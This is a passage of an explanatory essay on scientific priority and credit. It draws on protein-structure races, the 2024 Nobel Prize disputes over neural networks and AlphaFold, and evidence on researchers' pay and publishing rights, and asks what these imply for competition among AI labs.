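The left bracket is the quality of the work, and the right bracket is the share of the credit the team can expect to keep. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(−*t*) = 1 − 1/(2*s*), which has a solution only when *s* is more than a half.

If the winner takes everything (*s* = 1), the best time to publish is after 0.69 years, when the work is half as good as it could be. If the loser gives up 59 percent, as the biologists believed, the best time is after 1.88 years. At the measured 21 percent, there is no best time because waiting longer is always better. This is true even at 34 percent, the loss in later citations for novices.

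This assumes that time itself costs nothing, which is never quite true. If the reward shrinks by about 10 percent for each year of delay, every case has a best date:

| Share of the reward the loser gives up | Best time to publish | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 years | 91% |
| 21 percent (measured) | 2.17 years | 89% |
| 59 percent (feared) | 1.28 years | 72% |
| Everything | 0.65 years | 48% |

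The real penalty brings publication forward by about three months, and the exaggerated fear of it brings publication forward by almost eleven more. Overestimating the chance of a rival would bring it forward further. That overestimate can partly come true, because rivals do arrive sooner if everyone hurries.

A modest penalty can produce a serious rush if people think it is huge, so the strength of a race is poor evidence of how much the winner gains. None of this proves that fear makes real laboratories rush, and Hill and Stein did not test whether scientists slow down when they learn the true figures.

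### The case for the priority rule

There are good arguments for the priority rule. In 1994 the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued that it solves a problem of trust. Outsiders can't easily tell how hard a scientist is working, so paying for effort encourages people to pretend to work hard. Paying everyone who reaches the answer is no better because, as Hill and Stein explain the argument, the team that publishes second can't prove that it would have finished without help from the first team's paper. Rewarding only the first to publish avoids both problems and gives people a reason to work hard and disclose what they find.

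Philosophers have argued that giving credit to whoever is first spreads researchers over different projects. Philip Kitcher pointed out in 1990 that if every scientist pursued the approach most likely to work, nobody would try the others. Scientists who want credit will sometimes choose an approach that is less likely to work because fewer people are working on it.

Suppose five teams want to solve a problem. Approach A has a 60 percent chance of working and approach B has a 30 percent chance, and if both work, each is equally likely to get there first. If all five teams choose A, each has a 12 percent chance of the credit. A team that switches to B wins whenever only B works (a 12 percent chance) and half the time when both work (another 9 percent), so its chance rises to 21 percent. The switch is selfish, but it also raises the chance that somebody solves the problem from 60 to 72 percent.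 A second team gains nothing by following, since two teams on B would have only a 10.5 percent chance each.

Michael Strevens developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He treated any system of scientific rewards as a way of dividing resources among research programmes, and argued that the priority rule does this especially well when a second success adds little to the first. Society doesn't need to discover the same protein structure twice, so it makes sense to reward only the first discovery.

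Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, objected that Strevens's model assumes the winner automatically gets the credit. In practice, individual scientists credit whichever discoverer they hear about, and news travels faster from people with more contacts. They simulated communities of 100 scientists in which two people make the same discovery at the same time. When one social group had entered the profession later than another, members of the established group won 42 percent of contests against the newcomers and lost 17 percent, with the rest tied. Nobody in the simulation was biased or less able. If some people can expect less credit for equal work, the priority rule no longer gives them an incentive to choose the projects where they would be most useful.

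PDB data give the defenders some support. About 95 percent of projects did not end in a late race, so most teams avoided one another's projects. But the structural genomics groups did this better, though they were less interested in priority. About 3 percent of their first structures of a protein ended in a race, compared with 8 percent for other labs. These groups were deliberately looking for neglected proteins, and a funder can evidently spread people out by giving them that task. The most promising structures had an average of 4.75 people working on them directly, only slightly more than the 4.5 for the least promising.

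### What carries over to AI

These measurements would be hard to repeat in AI, which has no archive where labs deposit finished work in secret. Hill and Stein say another field would show the same pattern only if researchers agree on which projects are promising, losing the race carries a significant penalty, and extra time reliably improves the work.

AI researchers largely agree on what is promising when the target is a well-known benchmark or a famous open problem. They agree much less about new ways of building AI systems, so the worst crowding should be around visible targets. It is harder to guess how much researchers lose by finishing second. In structural biology, most of the citation penalty came through journal editors, but a lab that launches a model on its own website doesn't need an editor's approval. Users and reporters could treat the runner-up better or worse than editors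 do. Extra time clearly improves some work, such as safety testing, where another month can reveal faults that earlier testing missed, but it matters less for a proof that Lean has already checked.

A rushed result does less lasting harm if others can easily fix it. Hill and Stein contrast protein crystals with a 1960 survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If the ornithologist had published early with half the species, someone else could have added the rest without redoing the first half. A fault in the software around an AI model is also easy to fix, because the company can patch it the next day. A flaw from the model's training may be harder to fix, like a bad crystal. If the company has let people download the model, it can't take back their copies.

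Crystallographers are secretive because a structure is expensive to produce and easy to copy, and AI labs are in much the same position. Once a lab shows that something is possible, its rivals know what to aim for, and they can study its model's answers even if it publishes nothing about the method. So a scooped AI lab, like a scooped team of biologists, often has good reason to continue and build on the winner's work. But Dasgupta and David's defence of the priority rule relied on scientists having to disclose a discovery to get credit for it. When a lab can win credit for a secret method, the rule still makes it hurry, but the public gets less in return.

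Cost is probably the biggest difference between the races in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) and those in AI. A $120 million training run costs as much as a thousand protein structures. Grants and salaries funded the PDB races, and the scientists competed over how to use that money and how soon to publish. Their races are good evidence that people will compete for credit when there is nothing to sell, but not that credit can replace funding.

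The PDB figures leave out the customers an AI company might lose by coming second, so they are a rough guide to how much racing would remain if the commercial prize shrank and the funding somehow continued. Teams finished promising structures 11 percent sooner than unpromising ones in the plain comparison, and competition shortened projects by about 20 percent in the comparison with structural genomics. If AI researchers responded similarly, rivalry for credit would take a few months off a two-year project. They might respond more strongly if they overestimate the penalty for losing as badly as the biologists did.

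## What prizes and priority disputes show: the 2024 Nobel Prizes

The structures that biologists raced to deposit in the Protein Data Bank later became training data for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In October 2024, two of AlphaFold's makers won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, a day after two pioneers of neural networks won the physics prize. Other researchers soon complained that the physics prize had gone to the wrong people. Their complaints are good evidence that people in the field care about credit decades after the work, when little money depends on it, but there is less evidence that the hope of a prize made anyone work faster.

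### What the physics prize was for

John Hopfield of Princeton University and Geoffrey Hinton shared the physics prize equally. The official wording in *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* is "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". An artificial neural network is a large collection of simple units, called nodes. The strengths of the connections between them, called weights, change as the network learns.

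Hopfield's network of 1982 is an associative memory, which recovers a whole pattern from a partial or damaged one, such as a word from its misspelling. The Nobel Committee for Physics explains how it works in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024). Each node *i* has a state *s*ᵢ, which is 1 (on) or 0 (off). The nodes update at random times, and each goes by the total weight of its connections to nodes that are on:

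*h*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ

If the total is positive the node turns on, and otherwise it turns off. Hopfield also gave each state of the whole network an energy, using a formula that physicists already used for magnets:

*E* = −Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ (counting each pair of nodes once)

Under the rule, node *i* turns on only when *h*ᵢ is positive, which changes the energy by −*h*ᵢ, and turns off only when *h*ᵢ is zero or negative, which changes the energy by +*h*ᵢ. The energy therefore never rises, and the network settles in a valley. When the weights reflect which nodes are on together in the stored patterns, the valleys correspond to the memories.

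Between 1983 and 1985 Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and others turned this into the Boltzmann machine, which learns to produce new patterns like the ones it has seen. Its nodes usually follow Hopfield's rule but sometimes break it at random, so the network can climb out of a shallow valley. Over time it visits each state with a probability proportional to e^(−*E*/*T*), where *E* is the state's energy and *T* sets the amount of randomness. It also has hidden nodes, which can come to represent the causes behind the data, such as the edges of an object in a picture, rather than the data itself.

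In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) described the learning method as two phases. While the network is shown real data, connections between nodes that are on together become slightly stronger. While it runs freely, or is "dreaming", such connections become slightly weaker. Gradually its output in the second phase comes to resemble the data. The method was far too slow for large networks, but seventeen years later Hinton found a much faster version without connections between hidden nodes. In 2006 he and two colleagues used it to prepare networks of many layers for training, which most researchers had thought impractical. Others then found simpler ways to do this and stopped using Boltzmann machines. Hinton called them "historical enzymes" because they had helped the field through a change and were then no longer needed.

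A laureate might have been first to describe such a network, to prove that it settles, to make it learn with hidden nodes, or to persuade other people that deep networks could work. The objectors mostly have the earliest description in mind.

### The case for earlier inventors

The best-known objector is Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks and scientific director of the Swiss AI Lab IDSIA. Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025) announced a discussion of the award, and Schmidhuber set out his case in a reply, calling the prize a "Nobel Prize for plagiarism".

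Schmidhuber disputes Hopfield's priority by citing a 1972 paper by the Japanese mathematical engineer Shun-ichi Amari. Like Hopfield's network, Amari's stored patterns in its weights and recalled them from similar patterns. Hopfield cited two later papers by Amari on another subject but not the 1972 paper, which he also left out of a 2007 survey of "Hopfield networks". Schmidhuber disputes Hinton's priority by citing Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, who trained networks with several layers in Ukraine from 1965. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described an eight-layer network that he built one layer at a time and then pruned using separate data. Amari also trained networks with hidden layers in 1967 and 1968. Hinton and his coauthors cited none of this work in their 1985 paper on the Boltzmann machine.

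Schmidhuber accepts that the original omissions may have been innocent. His main complaint is that scientists who learn of earlier work should publish a correction and cite it from then on, and he says the laureates did not. That demand is reasonable whether or not anybody copied anything. "Plagiarism" is a much stronger word than this evidence supports, although the scientists Merton studied used it in the same way. Schmidhuber also has a stake in the dispute, since he says the 2006 work ignored his own 1991 method for preparing deep networks.

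He concedes that Hopfield added an analysis of how many memories the network can hold, and a proof that it settles if the nodes update one at a time. He considers the proof unimportant because Amari's nodes updated all at once, as do those of modern AI systems. But the timing of updates can determine whether a network settles. If two nodes are joined by a positive weight, with one on and the other off, and both update at the same moment, each takes the other's old state and they swap forever. If they update in turn, they end up both on or both off, and stay that way. Whether this makes Hopfield's network a new discovery or a variation on Amari's is the kind of question that Gross thought scientists settle by judgment.

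The Nobel committee did cite Amari's 1972 paper, in a list of earlier networks inspired by magnets. It credited Hopfield with the memory model, the use of energy to explain it, and later work applying the idea to other problems. The Lamarr Institute's *Thoughts about the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* defends the award by arguing that neither laureate ever claimed to have invented neural networks. This corrects some newspaper reports, but it doesn't answer Schmidhuber's complaint that the laureates failed to cite particular papers.

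In *Comment from Dr. Shun-ichi Amari* (2024), Amari said he was "very pleased" with the award and praised both men, while noting that the field's origins lay partly in Japan. He was more direct in JST's interview *Japan's Top Researcher in Neural Networks*, saying that a model identical to Hopfield's had already appeared in Japan and that others had rediscovered and advanced his group's ideas. He had wondered whether to write that the origins were in Japan or in Japan "as well", and chose the second out of respect for earlier American work. This closely resembles the conflict Merton described between originality and modesty.

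In *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* (2024), Stephen Grossberg, a neural network researcher at Boston University, wrote that he had introduced the equations of Hopfield's 1984 network between 1967 and 1972. In 1980, he and Michael Cohen had also tried to submit a proof that such networks settle, but the journal closed and the manuscript got lost, so the proof came out only in 1983. A colleague, Sara Solla, answered that he was ignoring Hopfield's 1982 paper, which had appeared months before the resubmission and had 27,946 citations, compared with 3,344 for the proof. Grossberg replied, "There is a difference between discovery and marketing." He has a point, since citations measure how much people used a paper, not who thought of the idea. But priority is based on publication, so the manuscript lost in 1980 doesn't count toward his claim.

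Amari, Grossberg, Hopfield and others all arrived at similar networks, so the idea looks like a multiple discovery. In this case, being first did little to speed up research. Amari published his learning method when computers were slow and enthusiasm for AI was about to fade, and he says that people had completely forgotten it by 1986. The later versions reached researchers who had computers fast enough to use them.

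### Who invented backpropagation

The most familiar dispute is over backpropagation, the method nearly all neural networks now use to learn. Reducing a network's error requires knowing how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Testing a million weights one at a time would take about a million runs of the network. Backpropagation calculates the effects of all the weights in one forward pass and one backward pass. It starts from the error at the output and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, using the results from each layer to calculate those for the layer before it.

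Seppo Linnainmaa described backpropagation in a master's thesis in 1970, but it was in Finnish and was not about neural networks. Paul Werbos worked out the method in 1971 and struggled to publish it until about 1982, when David Rumelhart reinvented it. Liu, in *Backstory of Backpropagation*, separates priority from "paternity", meaning influence on later work. On this view, Linnainmaa has only priority, while Werbos has both because neural network researchers took up his version. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made the method popular.

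After the Honda Prize, a Japanese award for technology, credited Hinton with inventing backpropagation, Schmidhuber responded with a 6,300-word critique. Hinton replied on Reddit, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation" (Synced, *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, 2020). He added that this was a rare case of an academic feeling he had received too much credit. He said that Rumelhart had invented the method independently, long after people in other fields, and that he, Rumelhart and their co-author had failed to cite the earlier inventors because they didn't know the history. He did claim that he was the person who clearly demonstrated that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations.

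The admission is credible, but Hinton kept claiming credit for the part he thought mattered most. He also didn't answer the complaint that his later surveys still left out Linnainmaa.

The Nobel committee took much the same view of backpropagation's history, though it did not give the prize mainly for that method. It wrote that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had "reinvented" the method in 1986, and it cited Linnainmaa and Werbos. It considered their training of networks with a hidden layer more important, because these networks could do things that are impossible without one. A simple example is answering yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on.

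In both disputes, the greatest honours went to people who showed convincingly that an idea worked, while the earliest author received a citation. If AI researchers expect this to continue, those who want prestige have a reason to seek computing power as well as ideas, because a convincing demonstration now often needs a lot of it. Their pursuit of credit would then depend more on funding than a mathematician's does.

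The disputes also show how hard some researchers will fight over credit when they have nothing to sell. Schmidhuber has argued about these attributions for at least ten years, and much of his effort goes into defending other people's claims. But arguing over who did something in 1972 doesn't produce new research, so a strong concern with credit doesn't necessarily make research move faster.

### Working in the hope of a prize

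A prize can cause the work it rewards only through the hope of winning it, and Hinton and Sejnowski had that hope. In 1983 they agreed that if only one of them won a Nobel Prize for Boltzmann machines, he would share the money with the other. According to NeurIPS's *Announcing the 2025 Sejnowski-Hinton Prize* (2025), a notice from a leading AI conference, Sejnowski declined his share in 2024 and Hinton used the money to set up an annual prize in both their names. Hinton recalled in his lecture that they were convinced they had found out how the brain works and expected the prize in physiology or medicine.

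The 1983 pact is unusually direct evidence of motive because it depends less on hindsight than most accounts do. But the two researchers discovered the learning method that same year and made the pact about work they had already begun, so the hope of a prize may have followed the discovery. Their later use of the money suggests that they cared more about recognition and friendship than about the sum, although neither was likely to need it at that stage of life.

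Hinton also kept working on neural networks after Boltzmann machines turned out to be too slow, even though most people in AI told him for years that neural networks would never work. In the University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024), he said that the research had been a lot of fun, the doubters slightly annoying, and that the advances came from letting scientists follow their curiosity. As with other early neural network researchers, curiosity and conviction explain his persistence better than prestige does, though he may also have wanted to prove the doubters wrong.

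The Nobel statutes allow up to three people to share a prize, and the physics prize went to two. The committee had room for Sejnowski or Amari, so the limit can't explain why it left either of them out. Both have since received other awards. Amari received a 2025 Kyoto Prize (Kyoto Prize, *Shun-ichi Amari*, 2025), and Sejnowski shared an award with Hinton for the Boltzmann machine (Salk Institute, *Terrence Sejnowski wins inaugural World Digital Technology Academy Award*, 2026).

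### AlphaFold, CASP and a team of 34

The limit mattered much more in chemistry. David Baker of the University of Washington received half of that prize "for computational protein design", and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the other half "for protein structure prediction", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024). A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Baker's group starts with a desired shape, looks for a chain that will fold into it, and then makes the protein to check. In 2003 it produced a protein with a fold that nobody had seen in nature. DeepMind's AlphaFold does the reverse, starting with the chain and predicting the shape.

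AlphaFold2, the version that won the prize, compares a protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives. If two amino acids tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The program combines this evidence with what it has learned from known structures to build a three-dimensional model, then feeds the result back in several times to improve it.

There is little dispute about when DeepMind's AlphaFold2 succeeded, because it did so in a public contest. Since 1994 the organisers of CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have given competitors the sequences of proteins whose shapes other scientists are still working out in the laboratory, as *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes. Accuracy rose slowly until 2016, then jumped in 2018 and again in 2020. In *The breakthrough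 in protein structure prediction* (2021), Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were among the 2020 assessors, called DeepMind's result "an astonishing breakthrough". AlphaFold2 scored 244.0 overall and the runner-up, Baker's team, scored 92.1, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), the paper by Jumper, Evans and colleagues that describes the method, has 34 named authors. Scientific American lists the five ways in which the Nobel rules allow a prize to be divided, and none would cover a team that large. The Academy gave shares of the prize to the paper's first and last authors, Jumper, who led the project, and Hassabis, who ran the company. Most members of a large AI team therefore have little reason to work for a Nobel Prize, though they may still want credit from colleagues. Leaders should have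 the strongest hope of a prize, and they also have the most control over budgets.

AlphaFold's results on the four tests are mixed. There is no sign that the researchers gave up pay for credit. Alphabet, which owns DeepMind and Google, covered the costs out of a very profitable business, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen if profits fell. It does show that a rich company will pay for years of research before there is anything to sell.

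DeepMind gave the results away, which is the clearest sign that it wanted something other than sales. *Where to From Here?* recounts that by mid-2021 DeepMind had released its code and, with a European research institute, predictions for nearly 250,000 structures. The collection later grew to cover almost all of the 200 million known proteins. Drug companies might have paid for early access, so the release probably cost Alphabet some income. Generosity toward science or a wish to attract recruits would explain this decision just as well as a desire for prestige.

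Alphabet also pursued the commercial prospects. In November 2021 it announced Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company led by Hassabis. DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without the code. Six months later, after scientists complained, they released the code for non-commercial use only. Alphabet became less open as the research became more useful to its business, which suggests that it will sacrifice only a modest amount of money for prestige.

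It is harder to tell whether DeepMind hurried because of a rival. CASP sets the same deadlines for everybody, so nobody can win by submitting early. After the 2020 contest, Baker's group built its own system using related ideas. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) describes that system and came out on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's paper. The timing fits a priority race, but we can't tell from it whether either team sped up. Baker did not lose much by coming second in 2020, since he later received half of the 2024 chemistry prize for his design work, while Hassabis and Jumper received a quarter each.

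### What happens to a field after a prize

Prizes may also affect people who didn't win them. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) examined 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and more than 11,000 research topics linked to the winners. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline. The matched topics had grown at the same rate over the ten years before the prize on six measures, including papers, citations and new researchers.

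The prizewinning topics began to outgrow their matched topics within a year of the prize. After ten years, they were producing 40 percent more papers than the matched topics and receiving 33 percent more citations. They also had 37 percent more newcomers and 47 percent more star scientists, meaning those in the top 5 percent of their discipline by citations. However, about 40 percent of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matches.

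Research funding doesn't seem to explain the growth. For the 2,853 topics where Jin and colleagues could check grants from the US National Institutes of Health, those grants did not rise after the prize. Topics grew slightly more after prizes that came with money than after those that didn't, but whether the honoured work was recent mattered more. This fits the idea that researchers treat a prize as a sign that a topic has a future and will bring more credit.

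Jin and colleagues don't claim that prizes cause the growth. Juries may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow quickly, and matching topics on past growth can't rule this out. The figures also don't measure total effort. A star scientist who moves into a prizewinning topic has less time for others, so prizes could change what scientists work on without speeding up science as a whole.

Winning a prize can even reduce a researcher's output. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, with other mathematicians who had been just as productive. After the award, the medallists published less than the others and spent more time exploring unfamiliar subjects. They may have felt freer to follow their curiosity.

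The chemistry prize's speed may be what matters most about it for AI. Hopfield waited 42 years for his Nobel, while AlphaFold2's makers waited four. A prize that might come within a few years is a better incentive than one that might come in old age. The chemistry prize also shows scientists at companies that the Academy will honour work done there. But such speed is still unusual. In March 2025 Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on reinforcement learning (teaching machines by reward) that they had begun in the 1980s. Any growth in the field caused by the Nobel Prizes would be hard to detect, because money was already making it grow very fast before 2024.

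AI companies also use the Nobel Prize as a measure of what their models can do. In the week of the 2024 awards, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay describing the powerful AI he expected as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most relevant fields. Such comparisons help explain the technology to investors and governments, but they are little evidence of whether the people building it want prizes.

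## What job choices show: publishing rights, pay and standing

Every researcher has to choose where to work, including the many who will never be considered for a Nobel Prize. When one job pays better and another brings more credit, they have to give up some of one to get more of the other, so their choice is better evidence of their motives than a survey answer. Economists can estimate how much pay people give up for credit. Their method works well for biologists but is harder to apply to AI researchers, because the best-paid AI jobs often also come with the most computing power and standing.

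### How a job offer puts a price on credit

A compensating differential is a difference in pay that makes up for some other difference between jobs. Employers have to pay more for dangerous work, for instance, because most people would otherwise take a safe job. Likewise, if scientists care about publishing, a company that forbids it should have to pay them more than one that allows it.

Suppose a scientist has two offers for the same kind of work, one that pays $150,000 a year and allows publishing and one that pays $180,000 and forbids it. Taking the lower offer shows that the right to publish is worth at least $30,000 a year to them, and taking the higher one shows that it is worth less.

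Comparing salaries at companies that allow publishing with salaries at companies that don't is a misleading way to measure how much pay scientists give up to publish. The best scientists can often get both high pay and freedom to publish. Their salaries raise average pay at the companies that allow publishing, even though each of them might have earned more at a company that doesn't.

The economist Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing different job offers to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first research post after a doctorate at leading universities and medical centres. Williams (2015) explains his method and results in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The sample included 66 people with more than one offer, who had 164 offers between them.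 A person's ability is the same whichever offer they consider, so it can't explain why one offer pays more than another.

Stern compared the job offers each person received and found that science-oriented employers offered about 20 percent less. He counted an employer as science-oriented if, for example, it let researchers publish, rewarded them for publishing or let them continue their earlier projects. The discount remained when he left out university jobs, so the gap between university and company pay doesn't fully explain it. When he instead compared salaries across different people, science-oriented employers seemed to pay slightly more, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

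The true value of publishing to these scientists could be higher than the discount. Contact with outside science may make a researcher more productive, and the researcher may then bargain for part of the gain. In Stern's model, the difference in pay between an open and a closed employer is

γ(φβ − α),

where γ is the scientist's ability, α is how much they value open science, β is how much more productive it makes them, and φ is the share of that gain they receive as pay. Suppose that someone with an ability of 1 values openness at $30,000, that it makes them $20,000 more productive, and that they get half of the gain. The open employer will then pay $20,000 less, not $30,000 less.

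The discount also reflects more than the desire for credit. Stern found that jobs with strong colleagues and a free choice of projects paid less too, and a curious scientist would want both. Williams points out that Stern's study doesn't rule out career concerns, so the biologists may be accepting lower pay now to get a better job later. The 20 percent is therefore probably more than they would give up for recognition alone, though it may be less than they would give up for open science as a whole.

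### Scientists who would give up publishing for nothing

Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work, and found large differences in how much they valued being able to publish. Some would refuse to give it up at almost any price. But of those most likely to seek research jobs in industry, more than a third would give it up without extra pay.

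In *The Price of Silence*, an early version of the project, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at companies that differed only in their rules on publishing. This holds constant the colleagues, projects and equipment that complicate comparisons of real offers. The weakness is that the job offers were hypothetical.

*The Price of Silence* reports that scientists who cared more about recognition from their peers asked for more money to stop publishing, as did those who cared more about contributing to society. Those who cared more about money asked for less. People who saw papers mainly as a way to get better jobs would give up publishing for a smaller premium than people who wanted to advance knowledge, presumably because more pay can replace what the job-seekers wanted from papers.

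Graduates of top universities, and those who thought themselves especially able, wanted a larger pay premium to give up publishing. But they also wanted higher salaries than other candidates even where publishing was allowed, so a company could not hire them cheaply by letting them publish. A company that doesn't allow publishing can pay little or no premium by hiring people who don't mind, but its staff may be less able.

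The premium also depends on how many researchers secretive companies need. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 35 would give up publishing for no extra pay. The 36th wants a 1 percent premium, the 37th wants 2 percent, and so on. If secretive companies need only 30 people, they pay no premium. If they need 60, they must offer 25 percent to attract the sixtieth. A small pay gap can therefore arise because secretive companies need few people, even if many researchers care about credit.

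Several frontier AI labs became secretive within a few years of each other. If many of their researchers valued publishing, the labs should have had to raise pay. Pay did rise enormously, but demand for AI researchers would have raised it anyway, and nobody seems to have repeated Stern's comparison using AI researchers' job offers.

### Why Apple let its researchers publish

For years Apple forbade its AI researchers to publish, which is the nearest thing AI has had to a test of how secrecy affects hiring. Apple was one of the richest companies in the world and could have paid a large premium, but Fortune (2016) reported that the ban had hurt its ability to attract the best people and made some outsiders doubt the quality of its research. Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research* reported that Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, had made a similar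 point about hiring the month before the policy changed. LeCun was competing for the same recruits, so he had reason to advertise Facebook's openness.

In October 2016 Apple hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, to direct its AI research. In December he told a large AI conference in Barcelona that Apple's ban on publishing was over. domain-b's *Apple to start publishing its AI research* (2016) quotes his slide: "Can we publish? Yes. Do we engage with academia? Yes." SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reports that he aimed to attract and keep top researchers. Apple's first paper came out before the end of December.

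This is decent evidence that enough of the researchers Apple wanted cared about publishing to make an unusually secretive company change its policy. It doesn't show that they cared about credit for its own sake. Google and Facebook offered both high pay and the right to publish, so a researcher who turned Apple down might have given up very little. A researcher who joined Apple also risked having no work to show the next employer.

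Interviews from the time suggest that companies had their own reasons to let researchers publish. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) reports that publishing still mattered to every interviewee who worked in industry, although some at startups accepted that they might not have time for it. The interviewees understood that companies let them publish to attract other researchers and look advanced. One company paid its researchers extra for publishing, so they weren't giving up anything to write papers.

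Moves from universities to companies are even harder to interpret. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) lists higher pay, a weaker "taste for science", and access to data and computing power that most universities can't afford as possible reasons for leaving. A professor who moves may want the salary, or credit for work that is only possible at a company.

### What happened when labs became secretive

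Apple became more open when its competitors already were, whereas OpenAI became less open in 2023, when it withheld the technical details of GPT-4. In September 2024 it went further with o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, by showing users only a summary of that reasoning. It gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. In August 2025 it released models that anyone could download, but not their training data.

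OpenAI grew from under a thousand employees in 2023 to several thousand two years later, which would be surprising if AI researchers valued publishing papers as much as Stern's biologists seemed to. Many of the new employees worked in sales or engineering and would not have published anyway, and the researchers were very well paid. Still, the growth makes it unlikely that secrecy alone keeps good researchers away from a leading lab. It is weaker evidence of how much they dislike secrecy, because those who wanted to work on the strongest models had few open labs to choose from.

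Google DeepMind is a better case because the terms changed after people had joined. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times spoke to seven current and former scientists and reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had tightened its rules on papers. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that DeepMind could now hold back some papers for six months and that researchers needed several people's approval to publish. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing research while balancing its competitive interests.

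ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, drawing on the same report, adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, including ones that revealed sensitive information about its Gemini models or compared them unfavourably with rivals. It also stopped some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems because it did not want to seem hostile. One anonymous researcher called a ban on publishing a "career killer", and some people left as a direct result of the new rules.

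A researcher can lose much of the credit for a result if a six-month delay lets a rival publish first, as late papers in structural biology show. The loss could easily be greater in AI, where a new model can replace the last one within months.

These departures are the clearest sign from a frontier lab that researchers will leave over publishing. But "career killer" is a complaint about future jobs, the explanation Stern couldn't rule out. Another former scientist complained that DeepMind had shifted its priorities from research for the public good towards products, which sounds more like a concern about mission. ITdaily also reports that Gemini teams got more resources than research teams, so some people may have left to find computing power. The accounts don't include how many people left or whether they took lower pay, and people angry enough to talk to a journalist are unlikely to be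 typical.

Companies across the industry still publish papers but have become more selective. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) followed AI papers from preprint to formal publication. Company researchers formally published only certain papers, favoured prestigious conferences and journals, and took longer to publish than academics. Because their preprints were already public, the delay did little to weaken their claim to be first. These choices suggest that company researchers feel less pressure than academics to accumulate publications, but still care about appearing in the most prestigious venues.

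### Why DeepSeek gives its models away

The Chinese lab DeepSeek publishes its methods and lets anyone download its models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has been unusually direct about the role of standing in this. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that technical people feel a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their innovation. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earned the company respect. Asia Business Daily's *"Stop Fare Evasion Now," Criticized by China* translates the same passage with the word "honor".

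He also thought openness attracts people to a company. When the interviewer asked how such a quiet company could compete for staff, he answered that the best people most want to solve the hardest problems. He said many of his researchers wanted to do research more than make money. He hired mostly recent graduates and doctoral students, looked for passion and curiosity, and let them use the company's computing power without asking permission. One of DeepSeek's best-known improvements, a way of cutting the memory a model needs, began with a young researcher's personal interest and took a team months to get working.

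Liang, though, said that publishing and open source "do not cost us anything", because rivals would catch up with a secret method anyway and DeepSeek's real advantage lay in its team. If so, the company's decision to share its work doesn't show how much it would give up to do so. DeepSeek probably does lose some revenue, since companies can run its models on their own machines without paying, but it also gains users and recruits.

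National pride is another explanation. Liang said that Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money from other people's inventions, and that China should become a contributor. He wanted DeepSeek to show that Chinese researchers could do original work. This is still a wish for recognition, but for a country. It could persist through a fall in profits as long as somebody was willing to fund the research.

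At the time, Liang financed DeepSeek through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. He said that he had no plans to raise money and that the real constraint was access to advanced chips. By the summer of 2026 he was talking to investors and considering a stock-market listing. *Despite China's 996 culture* (Royle, 2026) put the company's value at $60 billion and Liang's wealth at $37.9 billion. With that much money he could fund research for the sake of honour for many years, but he would also have a very large fortune to protect.

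A transcript of a nearly four-hour meeting leaked that July. Royle describes the audience as staff, but ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes it as investors, and Liang would have had more reason to make the company look good to them. Liang said that assigned work should take up no more than half of his employees' time, that they could do what they liked with the rest, and that they generally did not work overtime. In his view, people under too much pressure can't do research.

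A lab can attract researchers with recognition and interesting problems without making them hurry. ChinaTalk wrote that Liang did not sound like someone racing against time, but also that a company behind the leaders has reason to hope the race is far from over. If Liang's account is accurate, DeepSeek's wish for respect affects what it publishes and whom it hires more than how long its staff work.

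### The hiring contest of 2025 and 2026

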